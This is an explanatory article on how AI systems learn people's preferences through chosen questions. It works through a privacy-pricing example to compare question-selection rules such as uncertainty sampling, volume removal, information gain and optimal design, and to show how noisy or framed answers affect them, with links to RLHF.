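# How question phrasing and noisy answers affect AI systems that learn people's values by asking

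## How an AI system learns values by asking questions

In active preference learning, a computer system learns what a person prefers by asking questions, choosing each one based on all the answers so far. Researchers use it when nobody can write the goal down in advance. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, applied it to a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, which had to learn how much weight to give to staying away from a laptop, staying away from a person and holding the cup upright. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, discuss its use for moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

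The system tries to estimate a utility, a number that stands for how much a person values an option. People are poor at supplying such numbers. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) asked readers to rank the features of news articles by importance, and the rankings were a poor guide to which articles the readers preferred. Most systems therefore ask people to choose between two options and infer the utilities from their choices. The statistics for doing so go back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons and Dennis Lindley's 1956 measure of the information in an experiment.

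Developers use the same kind of data to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new responses. They then train the language model to earn high scores. Developers can collect all the comparisons in advance, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for treating data collection as a sequence of designed experiments, because human feedback is expensive and the people who give it differ in reliability.

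### The loop, step by step

An assistant might have to pick a storage plan for a user's data. A private plan keeps the data on the user's device, while a cheaper standard plan keeps it on a company's servers. The assistant must learn θ (the Greek letter theta), the number of dollars a month the user would pay to keep the data on the device. In this example, θ lies somewhere between 0 and 16. The assistant cannot observe θ, so it can only offer the two plans at prices that differ by c dollars and record which one the user takes. A user whose θ is 9 should take the private plan when it costs 5 dollars more and turn it down when it costs 12 dollars more.

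The loop starts from a current estimate, here a probability for each possible value of θ. Before the first question, the assistant might treat every value from 0 to 16 as equally likely. Real systems often start with more information. Merker and colleagues began with demonstrations of the task. Handa and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 list and rank ten features of news articles, such as whether the article discusses science, and allowed a wider spread of weights for the features near the top.

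Next the assistant picks a question by choosing a value of c. Most selection rules favour the value whose answer should narrow the estimate most.

To ask a user about a price difference of 8 dollars, the assistant has to put it into words, and it can do this in more than one way. It can say that "privacy adds 8 dollars" a month or that "dropping privacy saves 8 dollars" a month, though the plans and prices are the same. Handa and colleagues separated this step from the choice of question. A statistical model picked the pair of options, and GPT-4 then put the pair into words and made up an example article for each side. When they left out the wording, the 39 participants who had to interpret bare lists of features specified their preferences significantly less accurately, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

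Other designs arrange the steps of choosing and wording a question differently. In *APRICOT* (2024), a planning system for robots, a language model first writes a set of yes-or-no questions, and the system then picks the most informative one. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model writes each question directly from the earlier questions and answers, choosing and wording it in a single step.

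After the user answers, the assistant updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each possible θ by the chance that a user with that θ would give that answer, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If the user accepts the private plan at 8 dollars, high values of θ become more probable and low values less so. The assistant uses the new estimate to choose the next c, and the loop repeats until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. Handa and colleagues gave each participant five minutes of questions. Merker and colleagues asked 12 participants ten questions per task and recomputed the estimate after every answer.

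### Who answers, and what an answer costs

Machine-learning researchers call whoever answers the questions the "oracle", and some methods assume that its answers are always correct. The method in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) explicitly assumes that a person prefers A to B exactly when A has at least as much utility, with no error in the answer or in its recording. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) treats the error-free oracle as an idealisation that is useful for working out how many questions a method needs, and acknowledges that human answers may be noisy, especially when two patient profiles have nearly equal utility.

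The oracle is usually a non-expert, such as an end user, survey participant or crowdworker with no training in the subject asked about or in giving this kind of answer. Only the user in the storage example can know θ, but they have probably never put a monthly price on privacy before. ChatGPT's users are in a similar position when it occasionally shows them two responses to the same query and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that these users are the best judges of responses to their own queries, but have no incentive to answer carefully, and that the company has no practical way to check them. Someone who has practised a task with feedback is no longer a non-expert at it. For example, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to calculate a particular score for each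 of two paths through a simple game and to prefer the path with the better score.

Collecting answers takes time and, when people are paid to answer, money. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators averaged 56 to 57 seconds per judgement, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds, and took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes when they had to explain their reasoning aloud. At 56 seconds each, fifty questions would take a user about 47 minutes. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair.

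Careless workers raise the cost of collecting usable answers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the pronoun "they", crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 answers. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable answers. They could measure accuracy because the language task had correct answers. Nobody can check answers about a person's values this way, because nobody knows the true θ.

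An assistant with a single user can't pay other people for more answers, since only that user can supply them. Each answer also yields little information. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, note that a choice between two options carries at most one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss, so it matters a great deal what the system asks. Practice in some fields doesn't yet reflect this. According to the review in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), a decision maker's time is valuable, yet only two of the optimisation methods it surveys use active learning. The others draw questions at random, show a varied sample of options or keep presenting the current best one.

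### The logistic choice model

To update its estimate, the assistant needs a rule for how likely each answer is. The usual rule is the logistic choice model, which also goes by the names Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann. For the storage example it reads:

P(private plan) = σ(β(θ − c)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The left-hand side is the probability that the user chooses the private plan. The difference θ − c is that plan's utility advantage, which is what the user would pay for privacy minus its price. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. It is close to 0 for large negative numbers, exactly one half at zero, and close to 1 for large positive numbers. The e in the formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The parameter β (beta) is how consistent the user's answers are. At β = 0 the user picks at random whatever the price. As β grows, the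 user makes fewer mistakes and the answers approach those of the exact oracle.

For a user whose θ is 9, the model gives these chances of choosing the private plan:

| Extra price c | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| 8 dollars | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 9 dollars | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 dollars | 18% | 5% | under 1% |

Suppose β is 1 and all values of θ from 0 to 16 start out equally likely. If the user accepts the private plan at 8 dollars, the probability that θ exceeds 8 rises from 50% to 91%, and the average of the estimate rises from 8 to about 11.8 dollars. If the user then turns the plan down at 12 dollars, the average falls to about 10, and two-thirds of the probability lies between 8 and 12.

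Choices reveal only differences in utility because, as Liu and colleagues explain, adding the same amount to the utility of both options leaves every probability unchanged. In the storage example, θ is in dollars because the options have prices, but the assistant can learn only the product β(θ − c) from questions at a single price. A consistent user who slightly favors privacy at that price could choose the same way as an erratic user who strongly favors it. The assistant has to ask at two or more prices to tell them apart.

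Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) criticize the model in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*. They object that most methods treat all answers as equally reliable, whereas people give ambiguous answers both when two options are nearly identical and when they are completely different. The logistic curve handles near-ties well enough, but for options with little in common it can predict near-certainty where a person would hesitate. Liu and colleagues add that a single β per person is restrictive, because the same annotator may be reliable on some subjects and much less so on others.

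Merker and colleagues gave each feature its own β, which drops to zero when the person pays that feature no attention. Before the questions, the robot told participants which feature it was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it. The model then assumed that they ignored all the other features. Some participants found the cue helpful, while others preferred to balance the features themselves.

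That design is unusual because its predicted answer can depend on wording. The standard formula contains θ, c and β but no term for wording, so the assistant predicts the same chance of a yes whether the user reads that privacy adds 8 dollars or that dropping it saves 8 dollars.

### Three ways an answer can mislead

Suppose the user whose θ is 9 turns down the private plan at 8 dollars. The answer wrongly suggests that θ is below 8, and the assistant cannot tell from the answer alone why the user refused.

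The refusal may have been a slip, such as a misread price. With β at 1, the model assigns this refusal a 27% probability. This kind of error is response noise, which is random and doesn't consistently favour either option. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney-allocation study that repeated some comparisons in later sessions. On certain comparisons, 10 to 18% of participants' answers differed from their own majority choice, and answers varied more when the decision felt harder. Some users hardly try, and Cai and Li model the extreme case as a person who answers by tossing a coin.

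Random error averages out over many answers. If the assistant could ask the 8-dollar question 100 times and get independent replies, about 73 would favour the private plan. If it knew β, it could estimate from that 73% share that θ is 9 dollars. The typical error in this estimate would be about 23 cents after 100 answers and 7 cents after 1,000.

The wording may also have caused the refusal. Suppose "privacy adds 8 dollars" draws this user's attention to the cost, so the user answers as though privacy were worth 2 dollars less. The chance of choosing the private plan falls from 73% to 27%. The assistant's estimate is about 7 dollars after 100 answers to that wording and still about 7 dollars after 1,000, with a smaller margin of error. The shift does not average out, because it affects every answer. Asking at other prices will not reveal it either, because at each price a user with a θ of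 9 and this shift answers just like a user with a θ of 7 and no shift.

A framing effect is a systematic shift in answers caused by wording when the options and outcomes stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested for something similar in their game. To hold the underlying utilities fixed, they taught every participant how many points each event was worth. For some participants, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question that encouraged a particular way of judging. The new question shifted the answers significantly in some settings but not in others. They conclude that human judgements in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.

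Or the refusal may be accurate. After a pay cut, the same user may value privacy at only 7 dollars a month, which makes the earlier answers out of date. Pooling the old and new answers would give a figure between 7 and 9 dollars that the user never held. The questioning itself can cause this kind of change, because people facing unfamiliar choices partly form their preferences as they choose. In the kidney study, participants made 60 comparisons a day for ten days, and the weight many of them gave to each patient characteristic varied significantly between sessions.

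Keswani and colleagues distinguish this kind of lasting change from preference noise, in which a person's weights vary around a fixed centre from one question to the next. When there is only one number to learn, as in the storage example, symmetrical variation in θ has the same effect on the answers as random error added after the user has weighed up the plans. A lasting change shows up only when someone asks the same question again later, in the same words.

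## How the next question is chosen

The assistant scores each candidate price difference c and asks about the one with the highest score. It computes the score before the user answers, so the score must allow for both possible answers. The common starting point is p, the predicted chance that the user will take the private plan. To get p, the assistant computes this chance for each possible value of θ and averages the results, weighting each by how probable it considers that value.

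### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling means asking the question whose answer the system can least predict. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, in bits:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the assistant is sure of the answer and peaks at 1 bit when p is one half. Suppose the user never makes a mistake and every θ from 0 to 16 is equally likely. At a price difference of 15 dollars, the chance of a yes is 1 in 16 and the entropy is 0.34 bits. At 12 dollars, the chance is 1 in 4 and the entropy is 0.81 bits. At 8 dollars, the entropy reaches 1 bit, so the assistant asks about a difference of 8 dollars. After a yes, θ must lie between 8 and 16, and the answer is now hardest to predict at 12 dollars.

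The name comes from Lewis and Gale's 1994 paper *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, in which they trained a program to sort news stories by subject. The program repeatedly picked the stories it was least sure about, and a person labelled them. This cut the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500. Whether a story is about a given subject usually has a settled answer, so when the program was unsure, it still had something to learn. A prediction about a preference can also be uncertain because the user might choose either option.

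### Volume removal

Volume removal chooses the question that rules out as many candidate utilities as possible, whatever the answer. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) to learn how people want an autonomous car to drive.

The "volume" is the total weight of all the candidate utilities, which starts at one. When an answer arrives, the assistant carries out the multiplication in Bayes' rule but not the rescaling. The weights now add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the score as the expected shortfall:

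score = average over answers and over θ of [1 − P(answer | θ)]

For a yes-or-no question, the expected shortfall simplifies to 2p(1 − p), because a yes has probability p and removes 1 − p of the volume, while a no has probability 1 − p and removes p. If the user makes no errors, asking about 12 dollars removes three-quarters of the volume after a yes but only a quarter after a no, for an average of 0.375. Asking about 8 dollars removes half either way, so the assistant again asks about 8 dollars.

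### Expected information gain

Expected information gain is how much a question is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty about θ, in bits. The direct way to compute it is to take the entropy of the current estimate and subtract the average entropy after the answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that this takes a lot of computation. The assistant has to redo its update for every possible answer to every candidate question, and the entropy of an estimate with many unknowns is hard to compute.

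They used the fact that an answer tells the assistant exactly as much about θ as θ would tell it about the answer. The same score is therefore:

score = h(p) − average over θ of h(P(yes | θ))

The formula needs only the entropies of yes-or-no answers, which are easy to compute. It starts from the uncertainty-sampling score and subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the assistant knew θ. The resulting score is high when each candidate θ makes one answer very likely, but that answer differs between candidates. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

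In the storage example with β at 1, the answer at 8 dollars has an entropy of 1 bit. On average, 0.30 bits of that would remain even if the assistant knew θ, because users whose θ is close to 8 answer erratically. The question is therefore expected to provide 0.70 bits of information about θ. Of the available prices, 8 dollars is still the best one to ask about, so all three rules select it here.

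### Two equally unpredictable questions

The rules can choose different questions when some questions are harder to answer than others. Suppose the assistant has narrowed θ down to two equally likely values, 5.80 and 10.20 dollars, and β is 1. Question A offers the private plan for 8 dollars more. A user says yes with probability 0.9 if θ is 10.20 and 0.1 if θ is 5.80. Question B offers two copies of the same plan at the same price, and picking the left copy counts as a yes. The probability of a yes is 0.5 for either value of θ.

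For both questions p is 0.5, and the scores are:

| Score | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling, h(p) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Volume removal, 2p(1 − p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling and volume removal cannot distinguish A from B because both scores depend only on p, which is averaged over θ and so doesn't show whether the candidate values of θ disagree. For questions with two options, both scores rise as p approaches one half, so the two methods always rank the questions in the same order.

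Volume removal can score an uninformative question as highly as an informative one. Both values of θ start with a weight of 0.5. After a yes to A the weights are 0.45 and 0.05, and after a yes to B they are 0.25 and 0.25. The total is 0.5 in both cases, so the two questions remove the same volume. But when the assistant rescales the weights to sum to 1, they become 0.9 and 0.1 after A and return to 0.5 each after B, so the answer to B doesn't help it tell which value is right.

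Expected information gain is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. For question A, a 90-to-10 split would remain, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For question B, the full bit would remain, so the gain is zero. Calculating the drop in uncertainty about θ directly gives the same result for A, since two equally likely values of θ amount to 1 bit and the 90-to-10 odds after either answer amount to 0.47 bits.

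Bıyık and colleagues used a similar pair of questions to criticise volume removal. They also proved that a question with identical options gets the highest possible volume-removal score, however many options it has. They think the method works in practice only because the search usually stops at a different question that scores higher than similar ones. Even those questions can be nearly useless. Suppose a user's ideal speed for a robot arm could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which hardly anyone could answer. If the user prefers whichever speed is closer to their ideal, asking about 2 or 8 also splits the range in half and is much easier to answer. Expected information gain scores the easier question higher without an extra term for difficulty, and users in the study by Bıyık and colleagues reported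 that its questions were easier.

Uncertainty sampling is safe when answers are equally noisy for every question. Houlsby and colleagues note that an earlier version was designed for such measurements, where the subtracted term is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the ranking. Choices between two options don't meet this condition. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which uncertainty sampling kept choosing points near the boundary between the two answers, or in regions where the answers were mostly noise.

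### Four questions against thirty

If answers contain no errors, θ determines every answer, so the subtracted term is zero and expected information gain equals h(p). All three rules then pick the price that splits the remaining range in half.

Four answers narrow a 16-dollar range for θ to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 dollar. No other way of choosing yes-or-no questions can guarantee a one-dollar range in fewer questions, because going from 16 dollars to 1 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits and each answer carries at most one. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary*, a 2017 paper on finding such boundaries, gives the number of halvings as log₂(1/(2ε)), where ε is the largest acceptable error as a fraction of the starting range. The midpoint of a one-dollar range is within 50 cents of θ, so ε is 0.5/16 = 1/32 and the formula also gives 4.

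Random questioning takes much longer. Suppose the assistant draws n prices at random between 0 and 16, without regard to earlier answers. The user's answers then show that θ lies between the highest price the user accepted and the lowest price the user refused. If the user accepted none, the lower bound is 0, and if the user refused none, the upper bound is 16.

The n prices and θ are n + 1 points drawn independently and evenly from the same range, so they cut it into n + 2 pieces. By symmetry, each piece has an expected length of 1/(n + 2) of the range. The assistant's remaining range is the gap made up of the pieces just below and just above θ, so its expected width is 2/(n + 2) of the original. For that to equal one dollar out of 16, n + 2 has to be 32, which gives 30 questions.

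The gap widens as the assistant needs a more precise answer:

| Width of the remaining range | Halving | Random questioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 4 questions | 30 questions |
| 50 cents | 5 questions | 62 questions |
| 10 cents | 8 questions | 318 questions |

Halving always narrows the range to the width shown in its column, but random questioning reaches its listed width only on average. After 30 random questions, there is still a 41% chance that the range is wider than a dollar.

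Random questioning does so badly mainly because it asks many questions whose answers the assistant could work out for itself. Once the range is down to 2 dollars, for example, seven out of eight random prices fall outside it. If the assistant drew random prices only from within the remaining range, each answer would leave two-thirds of the range on average, and about 7 questions would bring the expected width below a dollar. Asking about the exact middle instead only cuts the number from about 7 to 4.

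### Looking one question ahead

Under these rules, the system picks the question that looks best now without planning later ones. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve it efficiently in every case. Bıyık and colleagues show that choosing one question at a time by expected information gain limits the loss in information. About 30 questions chosen this way are guaranteed to be at least 95% as informative as the best possible sequence of 10. This result assumes a finite list of candidate questions and no error in computing the scores.

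They also give a rule for when to stop asking. The designer assigns each question a penalty, for example based on the time it takes to answer, and subtracts it from the information gain to get the question's score. The system should stop when every remaining question has a negative score. The designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

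In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues prove that a robot should collect demonstrations of a task before asking about preferences. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one.

### Bayesian preference inference in large models

Computing expected information gain requires a probability for every candidate utility. These probabilities are easy to compute for a single θ but hard for a reward model with millions of parameters, because ordinary training produces one best set of parameters and no estimate of how far off it might be. Recent methods approximate the probabilities.

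Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train the reward model as usual and then fit a bell curve around its best parameters. The faster the model's fit to the data worsens as a parameter moves from its best value, the narrower the curve. They fit the curve only for the final layer, which had about 512 parameters in their test on a small language model, and treat the other parameters as fixed.

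To choose a comparison, their system draws one plausible reward model from the bell curve and takes the response which that model scores highest. It then compares this with either another strong response, which helps to identify the best one, or the response whose chance of winning has the highest variance across the plausible reward models. This variance correctly favours question A above, where it is 0.16, over question B, where it is zero. In 38 simulated runs on a standard optimisation problem with two variables, giving the two criteria equal weight required the fewest questions. Unlike the storage assistant, the system puts part of its effort into finding a good response rather than learning the utility of every response.

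*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) keeps the standard information-gain score for neural reward models. The score requires a sample of plausible reward models, and the paper makes sampling manageable by working in a smaller space than the full parameter space.

Both methods assume that people answer according to the logistic choice model. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which tunes vibration feedback to a user's taste, uses a very similar curve based on the normal distribution. It also allows for how confident users are in their answers. Because users' confidence is unknown until they answer, the system scores every candidate question as though the noise were at one fixed level. The scores therefore leave out some of what makes one pair of vibrations harder to compare than another.

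Merker and colleagues' robot tells people which feature to focus on, and its score for each pair of paths takes that focus into account. A pair that differs only in other features scores zero, so the robot tends to pick paths that differ in the feature it is unsure about. If people don't follow the instruction, the robot will overestimate how much it learns from their answers.

### Optimal-design selection

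Optimal design is an older branch of statistics concerned with getting the most out of a limited number of measurements. Instead of averaging over all plausible utilities, most of its methods start from the current best estimate and ask how much an answer would sharpen it. Liu and colleagues give the information in one comparison under the logistic model as:

I = p̂(1 − p̂) Δφ Δφᵀ

Here p̂ is the chance of a yes if the best estimate is correct, and Δφ lists the difference between the two options on each feature. In the storage example, the formula reduces to β²p̂(1 − p̂). If β is 1 and the best estimate of θ is 9 dollars, a question at 9 dollars gives 0.25 units of information and a question at 12 dollars gives only 0.045. A question comparing two identical plans gives none, because Δφ is zero. Optimal design therefore avoids question B, even though its answer is as unpredictable as possible.

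The same formula can help decide whom to ask. When two options are nearly tied, an annotator with twice the β provides about four times as much information. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together.

With a single unknown, more information always means a smaller error. With several unknowns, such as what a user would pay for privacy and what they would pay for speed, the information forms a matrix, and the designer has to decide which errors matter most. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true utilities probably lie. G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty in any single prediction. E-optimal design focuses on the combination of utilities that is most uncertain given the answers so far.

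Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use D-optimal design to train simulated robots. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that answers follow the logistic model. Their system collects a batch of paired movements, picks the most informative pairs one by one, then sends them out together so that several people can answer at once. It leaves p̂(1 − p̂) out of its matrix, which makes the matrix quick to update. Without that factor, the assistant would rate the 9-dollar and 12-dollar questions as equally informative.

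Optimal design needs an estimate of the utilities before it can choose the questions meant to reveal them, and early in the process that estimate may be poor. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) avoids this problem with a matrix that depends only on the questions, so a researcher can check before anyone answers whether a questionnaire can reveal the utilities. However, the matrix does not account for the benefit of asking questions near the point where the user would switch choices. Liu and colleagues raise a related concern about reward models built on deep networks, where the formula relies on a local approximation whose accuracy researchers have not fully studied.

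### What the answers are for

A system rarely needs to know everything about a person's utility. Houlsby and colleagues allowed for this by separating the unknowns of interest from the rest. In the storage example, θ is of interest and β is not. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies this idea to medicine. Clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and the system chooses the comparison that should reveal most about a treatment's effect in a particular group of patients, given how the clinicians weigh the outcomes. Information about other details of their preferences does not count towards a comparison's score. Computing this score exactly would take too long, because it requires simulating many possible preferences for every candidate comparison and every patient.

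Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D- and G-optimal design optimise for the wrong goal in RLHF. They want the reward model to predict correctly which of two responses people prefer, for every pair in a collection. This requires the sign of each utility difference but not its exact size. Suppose the confidence interval for the utility difference is 0.5 to 2.5 for one pair and −0.2 to 0.4 for another. G-optimal design would favour the first pair because its interval is wider. But that interval is entirely above zero, so it is already clear which response people prefer. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair, because its interval includes zero.

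Their simpler method scores each pair by half the width of its interval minus the size of the estimated difference. The first pair scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the second 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. They prove that the saving in answers can be large. For example, 99 of 100 unrelated pairs might have a utility difference of 1 and the other a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is then 10,000 answers for a method based on G-optimal design, which asks about every pair as often as the hardest one requires, and 200 for their own method.

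A second, more elaborate method has a guarantee that holds for any collection of pairs. Zhao and Jun also derive a minimum number of answers that any reliable method would need, and compare it with the main term in their count for this method. If people never split more unevenly than about 95 to 5 on any pair, the quantity behind the main term is at most 2.8 times its counterpart in the minimum. If splits can reach 99.3 to 0.7, that limit rises to about 19. The full count also includes other terms and constants, so the method is near-optimal only in this restricted sense.

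The guarantee also requires extra questions. The statistical result behind it holds only if the choice of questions did not depend on the answers, but active learning uses earlier answers to choose later questions. The method therefore finishes by asking all its selected questions again and estimates the final reward model from the new answers alone.

Zhao and Jun's preference for near-ties seems to conflict with the case for easy questions. Two options can be nearly tied because they are almost the same, like speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, or because large differences cancel out, as when a user whose θ is 9 weighs privacy against a price of 9 dollars. Almost identical options reveal very little under either approach. When large differences cancel out, the answer is highly informative about θ under the logistic model, even though the user is choosing almost at random. A system that learns well will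 ask many such questions, because its questions keep moving towards the point where the user is indifferent. Zhao and Jun's analysis rules out exact ties, since no number of answers would settle which option people prefer.

They leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose comparisons to improve the language model itself. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Since generating responses is cheap and human judgement is expensive, they generate many responses to each prompt and pay for judgements on only some of the pairs. They derive upper and lower limits on how far the trained model falls short of the best achievable one, and show that the choice of pairs affects both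 limits through a single information matrix. Their method chooses pairs to keep this shortfall small. It selects all the pairs before anyone answers, which suits companies that send out comparisons in large batches, but it can't use earlier answers to choose later pairs.

Han and colleagues, like Zhao and Jun, assume a fixed utility and answers that follow the logistic model, so neither analysis allows for people misreading a question in the same direction every time. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) addresses systematic error, but in answers from language models rather than people. Its method selects which comparisons to send to the biased judges, taking into account the information in a separate set of trusted feedback. To apply this method to the storage assistant, a designer would need some answers from the user that were known to be unaffected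 by wording.

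## What random error does to the predicted savings

The comparison of four questions with thirty assumed a user who never makes a mistake. Real users make mistakes, and how much of the saving remains depends on how often they do and on which questions.

The simplest model of response noise gives the user the same chance of a wrong answer on every question. Under the logistic choice model, errors become more frequent as the two options get closer in utility. Designers can also give each person their own error rate or β, which matters when a system pools answers from many people.

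### The same error rate on every question

Suppose the user picks the wrong plan 10% of the time, whatever the price. If θ is 9 and the user wrongly refuses the private plan at 8 dollars, halving rules out every value above 8. Even if the user answers the remaining questions, at 4, 6 and 7 dollars, correctly, halving ends with the range from 7 to 8. The user gets all four answers right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so halving ends in the wrong range 34% of the time.

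Errors also reduce the information in each answer. If the user errs with probability f, the expected information gain of the best possible question falls from 1 bit to:

information per answer = 1 − h(f)

Dividing the 4 bits the storage task requires by this figure gives the fewest answers, on average, with which any method could reliably find the right one-dollar range.

A method can get near this minimum only if it can recover from a wrong answer. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* describes one such method, Horstein's probabilistic bisection, which keeps a probability for every value of θ and always asks about the median. With a 10% error rate, a yes at 8 dollars puts 90% of the probability above 8, and the next question is at 11.56 dollars instead of 12. If the user refuses, 72% of the probability lies between 8 and 11.56, 18% below 8 and 10% above 11.56, so the assistant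 asks about 9.58 dollars next. Later answers can undo an early mistake because the probability of a value never drops to zero.

Castro and Nowak know of few guarantees for this method, although it seems to work very well in practice. Burnashev and Zigangirov proved one for a variant that asks only about evenly spaced prices. With 16 ranges, the chance of choosing the wrong range after n answers is at most 16rⁿ, where r = ½ + ½√(1 − (1 − 2f)²) and f is the error rate. At a 10% error rate, r is 0.8, and 26 answers bring this bound below 5%.

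| Error rate | Information per answer | Minimum average number of answers | Answers that guarantee a 95% chance of the right range | Chance that plain halving ends in the wrong range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | about 8 | 26 | 34% |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | about 15 | 55 | 59% |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | about 34 | 136 | 76% |

The guarantee is cautious, so a good method will usually need a number somewhere between the two columns.

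With a constant error rate, active learning needs more answers but keeps its main advantage. To make its estimate ten times as precise, an assistant that chooses its questions needs only a fixed number of extra answers, at least about six at a 10% error rate. An assistant that asks random questions needs about ten times as many answers in total, just as it does without errors.

### Errors on close calls

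The logistic model is more realistic than a constant error rate, under which a user whose θ is 9 would be as likely to answer wrongly at 1 dollar as at 8.99. In the logistic model with β at 1, this user answers wrongly 2% of the time at 5 dollars and 38% of the time at 8.50.

This pattern hurts active selection most, because uncertainty sampling favors questions where the user's options are nearly equal in value. If the assistant drew prices at random between 0 and 16 dollars, this user would err on only about 9% of the questions. Once an active assistant is asking about prices within 50 cents of θ, the error rate is at least 38%. A developer who measured the user's error rate on random questions would therefore greatly underestimate the error rate under active selection.

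Each question provides less information as the estimate improves. Suppose the assistant has narrowed θ to between 8.50 and 9.50 dollars, with every value equally likely. The best question is now at 9 dollars and provides about 0.015 bits, nearly 50 times less than the 0.70 bits expected from the first question. An answer from a user who made no errors would still provide a full bit.

Castro and Nowak worked out how quickly anyone can learn a threshold such as θ from answers like these. They measure progress by excess risk, which is how much more likely the assistant is to wrongly predict the user's choice at a random price when it uses its estimate instead of the true θ. Even with the true θ, some predictions would fail because the user makes mistakes.

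Their result depends on a number κ (kappa), which describes the answers near the threshold. The chance of a yes differs from 50% by an amount proportional to |θ − c|^(κ−1). If κ is 1, this difference stays above some minimum right up to the threshold, as it does with a constant error rate. If κ is 2, the difference shrinks to zero in a straight line, which is what the logistic curve does close to θ. Higher values mean a flatter curve. For κ above 1, the best possible rates after n answers are:

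active questioning: n^(−κ/(2κ−2))

random questioning: n^(−κ/(2κ−1))

The table translates these rates into the number of answers needed to cut the excess risk to a tenth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Error rate near θ | κ | Active questioning | Random questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays clearly below 50% | 1 | a fixed number of extra answers | 10 times as many answers |
| Rises to 50% in a straight line | 2 | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
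| Flattens out near 50% | 3 | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| Almost flat at 50% | very large | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |

The exponential advantage disappears if the user's answers approach a coin toss as the questions near the threshold. Active questioning still learns faster, but its lead shrinks as the curve flattens. If a user hardly cares about price differences between 7 and 11 dollars, their answers in that range give the assistant almost no information about where the threshold is. Castro and Nowak consider the straight-line case the most likely in practice, because small random errors in measuring the options are enough to turn a sudden jump into a slope. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), active questioning always needs fewer answers than random questioning at any fixed degree of flatness, provided the number of answers is large enough.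 This also holds for many problems besides thresholds.

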